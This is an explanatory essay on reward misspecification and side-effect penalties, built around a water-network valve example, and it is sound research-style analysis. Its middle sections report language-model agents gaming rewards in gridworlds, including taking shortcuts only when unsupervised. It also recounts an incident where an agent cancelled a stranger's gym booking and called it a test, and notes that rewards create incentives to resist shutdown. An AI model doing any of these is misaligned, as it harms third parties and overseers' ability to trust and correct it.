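| All open | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| All throttled | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A and B throttled, C closed | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| A throttled, B and C closed | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
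| All closed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Closing all the valves now scores no better than leaving them all open, so the added term removes the agent's reason to cut off the whole town. But the highest-scoring policy in the table closes district C, which contains the hospital. Only 1,000 of the town's 16,000 people live there, so the closure lowers the share of demand met by about 6 percentage points, while the share of leakage falls by almost 17. Closing both B and C also scores slightly higher than keeping everyone supplied.

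Repairing all three districts would change the result, because supplying everyone at throttled pressure would then score 0.90 and closing C would score 0.87. But if the repairs took weeks to arrange, the hospital would have no water in the meantime. The designer could prevent this by giving the supply term at least 2.7 times the weight of the leakage term, but might not think to, because equal weights look reasonable.

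In its 2024 price review, Ofwat, the economic regulator of water companies in England and Wales, set targets for both leakage and supply interruptions and attached financial incentives to each. The interruption measure is an average across all properties and counts only interruptions of three hours or more. A company that permanently closed district C would do very badly on it. But an agent scored this way could close every district for just under three hours each night without affecting the measure, while a repair that cut off supply for four hours would count against it.

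Another remedy is to reward leakage reduction less strongly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work in economics on agents with two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure well. Strong incentives for the measured task draw effort away from the other, so weaker incentives can produce a better result overall. In the valve case, the designer could stop rewarding reductions below 45 m³/h. Throttling would then earn the top score immediately, and neither closing the valves nor repairing the pipes would add to it. The agent would also have no reason to prefer throttling to closure.

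Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the rewarded attributes as conditions change. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the true value gained per unit of resources spent on it:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

If the designer rewards the J most sensitive attributes, small increases in the reward also increase the true value, provided the agent doesn't waste resources. This helps explain why a sensible designer might choose the leakage reward. At 50 metres of head, reducing leakage doesn't harm customers, so leakage is the right thing to work on. At 20 metres, any further reduction would cut people off, and the designer should switch to a reward that protects supply.

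The guarantee holds only while the agent stays close to the state for which the designer chose the reward, so the agent must change the world only slightly between the designer's checks. An agent that can close every valve between two weekly meetings can change it far too much. The condition about waste doesn't rule out closing the valves either, because no gentler policy brings the leakage to zero.

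### Costs that are still unlisted

Adding a term for customers also means deciding how to combine the effects on different people. The true value in the example is a sum that weights everyone equally, which Korinek and Balwit call a utilitarian welfare function. They contrast it with a Rawlsian one, which depends only on how well off the worst-off person is. By the Rawlsian measure, cutting off water to district C alone is as bad as cutting it off to all three districts, because the worst-off person has no water in either case.

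Korinek and Balwit doubt that a society can agree on a complete ranking of outcomes, but they think it can agree on many of the important comparisons. Nearly everyone would prefer a throttled network to a closed one. People might well disagree about whether 10,000 residents of district A should lose their water for four hours so that the district leaks 8 m³/h less afterwards. Korinek and Balwit want harm to others to be weighed properly, not always reduced to zero, so a reward that forbade all interruptions would also be wrong.

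Suppose the designer settles these questions, gives the agent the example's full true value as its reward and installs valves that can hold any pressure. With the pipes as they are, the agent would keep every district at exactly 20 metres, the lowest pressure that keeps the taps running, except during repairs. Each extra metre across the network would add 1.8 m³/h of leakage without supplying any more customers. The reward gives no value to spare pressure, which firefighters might want at a hydrant. It also leaves out contamination after a repair, because a customer with dirty water counts as supplied.

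The designer could also add terms for hydrants and water quality. But the agent can still worsen any attribute the reward leaves out if doing so improves the rewarded ones, and the designer can't check for harms that nobody has thought of.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an agent that keeps every unrewarded attribute at its starting value. If the reward matches the true value while those attributes stay fixed, every gain in reward is a real gain, and nobody has to decide how much the missing attributes are worth. In the example, such an agent could lower the pressure to 20 metres and save 54 m³/h without cutting anyone off. It could never repair a pipe, though, because every repair interrupts someone's supply. It would also need a way to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult.

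## What trained agents have done with similar rewards

Closing every valve is the best policy under the leakage reward, but training doesn't always find it. An agent might settle for throttling, which already earns a decent score, or never try closing a valve. Experiments with other flawed rewards give some idea of what to expect, though none shows an agent closing the valves of a water network.

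### A car that never joins the motorway

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated cars joining a motorway from a ramp. A standard model of human driving controlled most of the cars, and the agent set the acceleration of the self-driving ones. The aim was a short average commute, but the agent's reward was average traffic speed, which seems similar.

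Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of many sizes on this reward. The smaller ones learned to merge the self-driving cars into the motorway traffic, which slowed it slightly. The larger ones stopped the self-driving cars on the ramp. The cars on the motorway then didn't have to make room, and because they far outnumbered the stopped cars, the average speed rose. The average commute also got longer, because the people in the stopped cars were stuck.

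An invented example shows how average speed and average journey time can both rise. Suppose 19 cars are on the motorway and one is on the ramp, and each has 6 km to go. If the car on the ramp merges, all 20 drive at 25 metres per second and arrive after 240 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 drive at 30 metres per second and arrive after 200 seconds, which raises the average speed to 28.5 metres per second. If the stopped car then takes an hour to arrive, the average journey time rises to 370 seconds, because its journey gets longer for as long as it waits but its speed can't fall below zero.

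The valve agent would make a similar trade by closing only district C, cutting off water to 1,000 people to reduce total leakage. The leakage reward favours this trade even more strongly than the speed reward favours stopping a car. Closing a district always increases the reward because a closed district doesn't leak, while stopping a car increases it only if the other cars speed up enough to make up for the stopped one.

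The change from merging to stopping was abrupt. At a certain network size, the proxy reward jumped and the true reward dropped. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition* and found one with four of the nine flawed rewards they tested. In the traffic case, the change was probably abrupt because nothing between merging and stopping scores well, since a car that hesitates before merging slows everyone down.

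In the example network, even a simple agent could try every combination of three valves. A real network might have hundreds of valves and pumps. A small model might learn only to lower the pressure in such a network, while a larger one might also learn which valves cut off a district. Tests of the small model would show less leakage and normal service, so the company would have no warning about the large one.

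Factors other than network size also caused problems. When Pan and colleagues gave the traffic agent finer control over acceleration, its proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In an Atari game, longer training improved both rewards at first and then lowered the true one. A valve agent would show the same pattern as the Atari agent if it learned to partly close valves before it learned to shut them completely.

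Four of the nine flawed rewards did no such harm. One of them was for the Atari game *Riverraid*, in which the player flies a plane along a river and shoots enemies. It favoured surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. Larger models shot less but survived longer, and they scored well because the plane earns points at checkpoints.

Another of the nine resembles the leakage reward because it left out a harm. In a simulation of COVID-19, the agent set the level of social distancing, and its reward ignored the political cost of restrictions. The larger model imposed restrictions earlier, while few people were in intensive care, and so kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This failure is more open to dispute than leaving 16,000 people without water, because some people would call the agent's choices good policy.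 How bad it was depends on how much weight the political cost deserves.

### Language models in gridworlds

Language models have read a great deal about ordinary life, so they might notice harms that a reward leaves out. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, and the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-235B on text versions of the gridworlds by Leike and colleagues. Each model played 100 episodes of every environment across five random seeds, with at most 50 moves per episode. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

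Two of the environments are especially close to the valve case. One is Tomato Watering, with the bucket that makes every tomato look watered. In the other, Sokoban, which tests side effects, the agent has to push a box aside to reach its goal, and some pushes leave the box where it can't be moved back. In the table, the observed reward is the proxy and the hidden reward stands for the true value:

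| Model | Tomato Watering, observed | Tomato Watering, hidden | Sokoban, observed | Sokoban, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 | 37.42 | 28.52 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 | 41.18 | 34.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 | 42.40 | 34.10 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 | 32.32 | 22.82 |

In Tomato Watering, GPT-5-mini's observed reward was almost four times its hidden reward. The observed reward was still far below the maximum of about 55, so the model probably spent only part of each episode in the bucket. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had no gap between its observed and hidden rewards, so it apparently never used the bucket.

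The results for individual seeds suggest that the side effect was common in Sokoban, although the study puts little emphasis on the gap there, which is only 6 to 10 points on a scale that goes up to about 45. The gap never exceeds 10 points for any seed, and it is exactly 10 for three of the 20 combinations of model and seed. This pattern suggests that trapping the box lowers the hidden score by 10 points. If so, the models trapped it in roughly 64% to 95% of episodes.

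These scores are weaker evidence of reward hacking than they look, because the prompts mentioned neither a goal nor a reward. Each prompt gave only the grid as text, the symbol that marked the model, the four possible moves and the model's last few steps. The study left out the rest so that models wouldn't recognise a published test and imitate the safe answer. But a model can't deliberately maximise a score it has never seen, and some of the gap may come from wrong guesses about the grid's purpose. Wrong guesses can also produce good scores. In a test of whether agents resist being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect.

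The study tried to answer this objection with Boat Race, in which the agent should complete laps of a track. The agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but it can collect that reward by moving back and forth over a single tile. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a hidden reward of −9.06 without a stated goal and 21.96 when the prompt included the goal of completing laps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached 48.42 without a stated goal, so the study concludes that the missing goal wasn't the main problem.

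That conclusion seems too strong. Stating the goal closed more than half of the difference between the two models. Without the stated goal, Qwen3-235B-Instruct had an observed reward of −19.94, which suggests that it was failing at the task and not exploiting anything. The test also covered only one model in one environment, so it doesn't establish what happened in Tomato Watering or Sokoban.

The study's training experiments are better evidence, because the reward shaped the models' behaviour in them. The study trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning. The training environments included Boat Race and Absent Supervisor, but not Tomato Watering or Sokoban. In Absent Supervisor, the agent can take a shortcut that lowers its observed reward only when a supervisor is present, but always lowers the hidden reward.

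Before training, all four models scored near the bottom in both environments, and the observed reward wasn't running ahead of the hidden one. The table shows roughly where the two larger models ended up:

| Environment | Model size (billion parameters) | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 7 (two of three runs) | 25 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor | 14 | 40 | 25 |
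| Boat Race | 7 and 14 | 22 | 0 |

Training therefore improved both the observed reward and what the designers wanted, but it improved the observed reward more, leaving a gap between the two. The 14-billion-parameter runs stopped early for lack of computing power, so their gap might have been different if they had finished.

In the study, giving credit for individual steps, letting the model see more of its own history and rewarding more varied output all failed to prevent this. A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor, but the model still settled on it.

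The study attributes these results to poor exploration, since a model that finds a rewarding habit early stops looking for alternatives. This may be right for Absent Supervisor, but it is less convincing for Boat Race. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned an observed reward of about 24 by completing laps, hardly more than the 22 that the trained models got from going back and forth, so an agent that had tried both would have had little reason to prefer laps. Better exploration would make the valve agent more likely to find the harmful policy, which has the highest reward.

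### A stranger's place on a waiting list

In August 2026, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported a case outside the laboratory. According to Business Today's *AI assistant hacks gym booking system in first known Australian autonomous cyberattack*, a Melbourne man named Andrew was using OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on its user's behalf, to book gym classes. The model was Anthropic's Claude. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a class, and Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) reports that he asked whether the agent could move him to the top.

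The agent discovered that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and it cancelled the booking of the first person on the list. It told Andrew that the cancellation had been a test. Andrew moved up to third place, and when he asked the agent to restore the other person's booking, it couldn't.

The second and third people on the list would also have moved up one place each, and a stranger whom the request didn't mention lost their place entirely. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), which advises the public on cyber security, linked the incident to specification gaming.

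In this incident, the goal was an ordinary sentence rather than a numerical reward. A person asked the same favour by a friend would normally know not to cancel a stranger's booking. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield hoped that AI systems could learn such implied terms, and Claude's training text surely included enough about queues for it to learn them. The incident suggests that an agent can learn a norm and still not apply it. Liming Zhu of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, says that explicit rules against cancelling other people's bookings would help but could never cover every way an agent might find to reach its goal.

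However, the published accounts of this incident all seem to rest on ABC's report, and they differ on some details. Schneier on Security says the agent booked classes several weeks ahead, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* says months. A single incident also doesn't show how often agents with similar requests leave other people's bookings alone.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

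Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely. Building on this observation, Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising an agent for reaching situations that are rare under a trusted base policy. Their definition of reward hacking already requires the proxy and true rewards to correlate under such a policy.

The correlation between average speed and commute time can reverse when different behaviour produces the data. Laidlaw and colleagues found that higher average speed went with shorter commutes under ordinary human driving, but Pan and colleagues found that it went with longer commutes in runs of their trained agents.

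To measure the distance between two policies, Laidlaw and colleagues use the *occupancy measure*, the share of time a policy spends in each state taking each action, with later steps discounted. For each combination of state and action, let ρ be the agent's share divided by the base policy's share. The distance is

χ² = the agent's average of (ρ − 1)

If the agent behaves exactly like the base policy, ρ is always 1 and the distance is zero. If it does something the base policy never does, the distance is infinite. The agent then maximises

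average proxy reward − λ√χ², where λ = σ√(1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward. With this λ, any policy that scores higher than the base policy on the penalised objective also has a higher true reward.

The proof splits the proxy reward into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder. If both rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the remainder has a variance of 1 − r² under the base policy. Switching to another policy can raise the average of the remainder by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), so any larger gain in the proxy reward must come partly from a gain in the true reward. The guarantee applies only to policies that stay within the states and actions of the base policy.

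The operators of the example network could serve as the base policy. Suppose they leave all the valves open half the time and throttle them the other half. As long as nobody loses water, r is 1, so the formula gives λ = 0. The guarantee covers permanent throttling but not closure, which the operators never tried. If a designer overlooked this condition and trained the agent with λ = 0, there would be no penalty, and the agent would close the valves.

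Now suppose that the operators also close district A once a year for a four-hour repair, with B and C open for half of that time and throttled for the rest. New leaks replace the ones they repair. Those four hours reduce the correlation from 1 to about 0.09, because 10,000 people lose their water while leakage falls. The formula now gives a λ of about 22.4:

| Policy | Gain in proxy reward per hour over the operators | Penalty per hour |
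|---|---|---|
| All throttled permanently | 22.5 | 22.4 |
| A closed for repair permanently, B and C throttled | 32.5 | about 1,480 |
| All closed permanently | 67.5 | infinite |

The penalty rules out both closures by a wide margin, but it also cancels almost all of the benefit of throttling. Reducing λ to a tenth of this value would still make both closures unattractive and would leave most of that benefit, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

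Developers of language models already use a related penalty. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how standard training from human feedback penalises a model for moving away from a reference model. This penalty uses a different measure, the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of ρ and so grows much more slowly than √χ². Keeping district A closed for repair makes that state 4,380 times as common as it was under the operators. The KL divergence for this policy would be only about 8.4, while √χ² is about 66.

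The penalty in language-model training also compares the two models' actions in each situation, not how often they reach it. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the two comparisons are equivalent. For an agent that acts over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement. In their simulation of a diabetes patient, the agent gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, and the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. A valve agent could likewise close each valve slightly more every hour than an operator would, until the pressure was gone.

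Laidlaw and colleagues compared these penalties in several simulations, including the tomato gridworld. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better, as the median of five training runs. Both penalties in it use χ²:

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
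| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did worse than its base policy. The occupancy penalty prevented this in all four environments, and in three of them it brought the agent close to or above the score from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, it achieved little of the possible improvement. These figures somewhat overstate what a designer could expect in practice, because they use the best penalty weight for each method, and a designer who can't measure the true reward wouldn't know which weight that is.

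The choice of base policy matters just as much. The training in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* included a small KL penalty, but the gaps still appeared. A larger penalty might not have helped, because the untrained models scored near the bottom and staying close to them would have kept scores low.

Current operators are a much better reference, but the penalty would also discourage improvements they have never tried. If they had never repaired a pipe, the agent couldn't repair one. It also couldn't lower the pressure to 20 metres if they had never gone below 25, even though customers would still have water.

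The standard would also include the operators' bad habits. In a town that rations water by closing districts on alternate days, the records would show each district's valves closed half the time. Closing them permanently would only double that time, so √χ² would be 1, about the same as for permanent throttling in the example. The correlation between proxy and true value would be negative in such a town, so the guarantee wouldn't apply. But a designer who had never written down the true value couldn't calculate that correlation, and couldn't detect the problem from the leakage figures alone.

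## Choosing what to compare the agent's effects with

The penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues propose depends on how far an agent's behaviour departs from that of its operators. A *side-effect penalty* depends on results instead. The designer chooses a reference state for the network, called the *baseline*, and the agent loses points according to how far the actual state differs from it:

penalised reward = proxy reward − λ × d(actual state, baseline state)

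Here d is the *deviation measure*, the formula that turns the difference into a number, and λ is the *penalty weight*, which sets the penalty for each unit of difference. If d counts dry taps, for example, the agent can lower the pressure to 20 metres without a penalty, even if no operator has ever tried it.

Amodei and colleagues suggested such a penalty in 2016 and called it an impact regularizer. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, used nearly the same formula, U = u − μR, where u is the system's goal, R is its impact on the world and μ is the weight on that impact. They wanted an alternative to listing everything a system must not do. Such a list might start with bans on killing and imprisoning people, and it has to grow as the system becomes capable of more.

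Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be harmful on average, because the existing state of the world may reflect what people want. Homes, fire hydrants and dialysis machines depend on the current water supply. A penalty on changing the supply could protect the hydrants even if the designer never thought of them.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues separated the choice of baseline from the choice of d and found that a poor baseline can cause new problems. To see this in the example network, let d be the number of people who have water in one state but not in the other, and let λ be 0.1. This d only stands in for more general measures, since a designer who could write it would already have thought of the customers. Closing district C in a throttled network gains the agent 15 points an hour, but incurs a penalty of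 100 points in any hour when the district would have water in the baseline.

### Comparing with the starting state

The simplest baseline is the state of the network when the agent starts work. Amodei and colleagues call this approach very naive, because the agent would resist every change, including natural changes and those people make.

Suppose the town's storage tank is full when the agent starts at midnight, and d measures the water level in the tank. When people shower and make breakfast in the morning, the level drops and the agent loses points for something it didn't do. It can prevent this by closing the delivery valves, which keeps the tank full. Closing them also stops the leaks, so the penalty would add to the agent's existing incentive to cut off the town's water.

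Counting people instead of measuring the tank would remove that second reason, but the agent would still lose points when a new housing estate got water. It could avoid the loss by keeping the estate's valve shut.

### Comparing with a network the agent never touched

The *inaction baseline* is the state the network would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The residents would have drawn down the tank anyway, so the agent has no reason to stop them.

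However, this baseline can penalise the benefits of the task. Suppose d measures the level of the reservoir, and the agent has had all three districts repaired and left the valves open. The network now leaks 18 m³/h instead of 90, so after a week the reservoir holds about 12,100 m³ more than it would have without the agent. The agent loses points for this difference and can recover them by releasing the saved water into the river. Water released through a drain isn't leakage, so the proxy reward doesn't fall, but the repairs no longer save any water.

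Undoing one's own effects in this way is called *offsetting*. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) traces harmful offsetting to rewards that cover completing a task but not the consequences that made it worth doing. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) offers one remedy, which is to reward every state in which the task remains done, so that the agent loses reward by undoing it. The leakage reward already works like this, because the agent earns it every hour. It gives the agent a reason to preserve the repairs but not the saved water, which the designer would have to reward separately.

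Lindner and colleagues also object to this remedy because a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may make the agent accept other side effects. They add that the reward gives the agent a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it would then stop receiving the reward.

Some offsetting is useful. Suppose the agent closes district C to repair its pipes. The district would have water in the inaction baseline, so the agent loses 100 points for every hour of closure. Once the crew has finished, the agent loses only 3 points an hour for leakage if it supplies the district at throttled pressure, so it reopens the valve.

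Undoing older changes is riskier because people may have made decisions based on them, as Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency*. For example, if the agent had throttled district B for a year, residents might have fitted pumps to boost the pressure, and a sudden return to 50 metres could damage their plumbing.

### Comparing each hour with doing nothing

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline* to prevent offsetting. It compares the state after the agent's latest action with the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing only at that step. The water saved last week is in the reservoir either way, so the agent no longer loses points for it, and releasing it would count as a change. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses this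 baseline, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on Turner and colleagues' penalty.

The drawback is that a closed valve becomes part of the baseline an hour later. The next table shows what the agent gains and loses by closing district C for good instead of leaving it throttled:

| | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from lower leakage, every hour | 15 | 15 |
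| Penalty in the first hour | 100 | 100 |
| Penalty in each later hour | 100 | 0 |
| Total change in return at γ = 0.99 | −8,500 | +1,400 |

With the stepwise baseline, the agent's reward has made up for the penalty by the seventh hour. To deter the closure, λ would have to be above 1.5, while 0.015 is enough with the inaction baseline. Turner and colleagues consider it an advantage that the stepwise baseline doesn't penalize the agent repeatedly for the same action. This makes sense for their example of a robot that rescues a vase, because an intact vase does no harm. But people without water suffer for every hour that the valve stays closed.

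The same problem arises after repairs. Once the crew has finished in district C, the agent avoids losing 3 points an hour by leaving the district closed. Reopening it would add another 100-point penalty, because it would give water to 1,000 people who otherwise wouldn't have it. If d counted only losses of supply, reopening would carry no penalty, but the agent would still have no reason to do it.

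In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues made this point with an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. Wind will blow in and knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the stepwise baseline does not penalise the agent for leaving it open. They therefore recommended the inaction baseline, although the 2018 paper had favoured the stepwise one.

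Turner and colleagues explain that the stepwise baseline assumes people and processes keep adjusting to what the agent does. This is reasonable if water pressure drops, because residents can compensate with pumps, but a pump doesn't help residents behind a closed valve.

A post on the Alignment Forum, which Flo summarised for the Alignment Newsletter, describes a trade-off between penalising delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. One of its suggestions is to restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a reward. This could work if the reward came only when a job was finished. But the leakage reward comes every hour, so the baseline would restart every hour and become the stepwise baseline.

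Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the inaction baseline runs for a fixed period, such as a day, and then restarts. The agent would have a reason to reopen a district after a four-hour repair but not to undo last year's changes. However, it could close district C at 11 pm and lose points for only one hour, because the baseline would restart at midnight with the valve already closed.

Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what, to separate the two kinds of offsetting. The agent would not undo the consequences of reaching its goal, but it could undo anything else. Saved water is a consequence of low leakage, so the agent would leave it in the reservoir. Closing a valve for repairs is only a means to low leakage, so the agent could reopen the valve. The designer would need a reliable graph and a definite goal state. The leakage task has no definite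 goal state, and Lindner and colleagues leave such tasks as an open problem.

### Tests of the three baselines

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in small gridworlds. In Sushi, a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a person who will eat it. The agent must reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it removes the dish from the belt. In Vase, a vase will break when it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off the belt.

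The table shows what the agents learned when d was relative reachability, which measures how many states the agent has made harder to reach:

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Took the dish off the belt | Kept the vase safe |
| Inaction | Left the dish alone | Took the vase off, then put it back |
| Stepwise inaction | Left the dish alone | Kept the vase safe |

In Sushi and Vase, agents penalised using the wrong baseline did worse than agents with no penalty. On a scale from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the best possible, agents with no penalty scored 0.8 in Sushi and 0.98 in Vase. Agents with the wrong baseline scored 0, even though Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty weights and used the best one.

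The choice of d also affected the results. One version of relative reachability ignores any change that the agent can reverse. With that version, taking the vase off the belt carried no penalty, so the agent had nothing to offset and kept the vase safe even with the inaction baseline.

Krakovna and colleagues returned to Sushi in a 2020 paper, with an agent that earned extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable, as estimated by a small neural network. The agent interfered with the dish an average of 0.64 times per episode without a baseline and 0.05 times with the inaction baseline.

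Neither Sushi nor Vase includes a temporary change that the agent ought to reverse, such as closing a valve for repairs. This probably makes the stepwise baseline look better than it would in a water network. The door example includes one, but it is a worked example, not an experiment.

### Effects that take hours to appear

If the agent closes district B's valve at noon, groundwater seeping into the empty pipes may contaminate them by evening. At one o'clock the pipes are still as clean as they would have been with the valve open, so an immediate comparison shows no difference in water quality. By evening the stepwise baseline already includes the closed valve and the dirty pipes, so the agent never loses points for the contamination.

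Turner and colleagues deal with such delays by simulating two futures:

1. In one future, the agent takes the action it is considering and then does nothing.
2. In the other, the agent does nothing from the outset.
3. The penalty depends on the difference between the two futures after a set number of steps.

They used nine steps. With hourly steps, this would catch contamination present at nine in the evening but miss any that first appeared later. Krakovna and colleagues instead average over all future steps, giving later ones less weight. At γ = 0.99 an hour, contamination that starts six hours after the closure and never clears would still have about 94% of its full weight. But this doesn't restore the hourly penalty for closing district C, because the average number of people cut off is still 1,000 and the agent is penalised for them only once.

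Turner and colleagues tested one agent that compared effects only a single step ahead. It failed a test that required it not to disable its own off-switch, and they attribute the failure to the delay between the action and its effect. With their discount factor of 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1 when the comparison is one step ahead, but 250 when the comparison is with the eventual shutdown.

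Simulating two futures creates a problem for repairs, because the simulated agent does nothing after its first action. A four-hour closure is therefore permanent in the simulation, and the agent receives the same penalty whether or not it plans to reopen the valve. If d measures the water that reaches people's taps, the contamination doesn't appear in this future, because the valve never reopens. It appears only when the agent considers reopening the district, and then it counts against reopening.

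Lindner and colleagues give the similar example of an agent that can jump in the simulation but can't prepare to land. They suggest letting the simulated agent follow its actual policy, so the comparison would include a planned reopening of the valve. The simulation would then need to model everything the agent might do, while the original method only needs to predict what happens if the agent does nothing after its first action.

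Even the original method would be hard for a water company to use, because the company would have to predict pressure, demand, groundwater and water quality for hours or days ahead. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model in 2018, as did Turner and colleagues for their planning agents, but a perfect model is easy to build for a gridworld. The designer may not have to list contamination as a harm, but someone still has to include it in the model. If the model left out groundwater, neither simulated future would contain any contamination, and the agent would not be penalised for causing it.

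The agents in the 2020 experiments used a simpler method. They learned from experience what happens when they do nothing, and assumed that nothing would change in any state where they hadn't yet tried doing nothing. In the gridworlds, this worked about as well as a perfect model. In a water network, the agent would have to leave a district closed for hours to find out what happens, and until then it would assume that the pipes stayed clean.

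Chance also complicates the comparison. A main might burst in one simulated future and not in the other just because the two simulations used different random numbers. Armstrong and Levinstein propose comparing probabilities instead of single futures. If closing a valve raised the chance of a burst from 10% to 11%, the agent would be penalised only for the increase of one percentage point.

Krakovna and colleagues would rather expose both futures to the same chance events, so that a burst unrelated to the agent's action happens in both. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to do this in the real world, where nobody can rerun the same night with the valves in a different position.

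### When doing nothing is dangerous

In a control room, doing nothing could mean leaving a pump on until a tank overflows or letting a burst main run all night. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a motorway, which will probably crash if its driver does nothing. They argue that a baseline should represent a safe course of action.

If doing nothing would lead to harm, a penalty that compares the agent's effects with inaction can let the agent cause similar harm without losing points. Krakovna and colleagues describe a self-driving car on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash. The agent would lose no points for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would spill it anyway. Similarly, suppose a burst main will empty the town's tank by morning unless someone isolates the burst. Inaction would leave all 16,000 people without water from the morning onwards,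 so from then on the agent could keep every valve closed without a penalty. If it isolated the burst and saved the supply, it would lose points because the result would differ from that of inaction.

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues defended a baseline that represents what happens by default, whether or not that is safe. They argued that the agent doesn't cause the bad outcomes of doing nothing, so those outcomes aren't its side effects. This is reasonable for a robot that happens to be in the room when a pipe bursts, but much less convincing for the valve agent, which has replaced the operators who would have dealt with the burst.

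Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline suits this case better, because it is a world in which nobody ever succeeded in switching the system on, so the operators would still be running the network. To give the system a definite alternative for comparison, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine sending the start signal through a noisy medium, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of blocking it. They admit that people would probably try again. If the water company did so the next morning, the baseline would soon include the agent's own closures, so the designer would have to rule out a second attempt.

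A more practical baseline is the company's current operating procedures. Amodei and colleagues suggest replacing inaction with a policy known to be safe but not the best available. Each hour, the agent could compare its action with what the operators would do in the same situation. They would isolate a burst and turn off the pump before the tank overflowed. They would also reopen district C after a repair, so the agent would lose 100 points for every hour it left the district closed. The saved water would be in the reservoir under both policies, so the agent would have no reason to release it.

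Comparing the agent's effects with what the operators would have done requires a detailed description of their behaviour. A timetable of routine valve movements wouldn't be enough, because it wouldn't include reopening a district that the operators had never closed. Lindner and colleagues warn that designing a safe policy from expert knowledge takes a lot of time and isn't always possible. The description would also apply to only one network, so the penalty would lose some of the generality that made it attractive. And the agent could copy the operators' bad habits, such as rationing, without being penalised.

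A commenter on the Alignment Forum post suggests training a simpler policy as the baseline. The company might then not have to write out its procedures, but it would need to choose a suitable training goal. A policy trained on the leakage reward could learn to close the valves, and the agent would then lose points for keeping them open. Training the policy to imitate the operators would avoid this, but their records may contain few bursts or other emergencies to learn from.

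## Measuring the change: reachability, attainable utility and other people's welfare

So far, the deviation measure d has been a count of people with water. Two of the best-known general measures, relative reachability and attainable utility, don't need a list of possible harms. They depend on what the agent could still do after its action. Since the agent can always reopen a valve, both give a very small penalty for closing one. Penalties based on other people's welfare handle the closure much better, but the designer has to know what those people want.

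### States that become harder to reach

The 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues starts with a simple measure called *unreachability*, which depends on how hard it would be for the agent to get back to the baseline. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x:

R(x; y) = the highest average of γᵣᴺ that any policy achieves

Here N is the number of steps from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γᵣ is 0.99, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.99, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γᵣ is 1, R is the probability of ever reaching y from x. Unreachability is 1 − R(actual state; baseline).

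This measure is flawed because it gives any irreversible change the maximum penalty. If the crew has repaired a pipe in district B, the agent can't bring back the old crack, so its penalty under the inaction baseline is already 1. The penalty would still be 1 if the agent then burst every main in the town.

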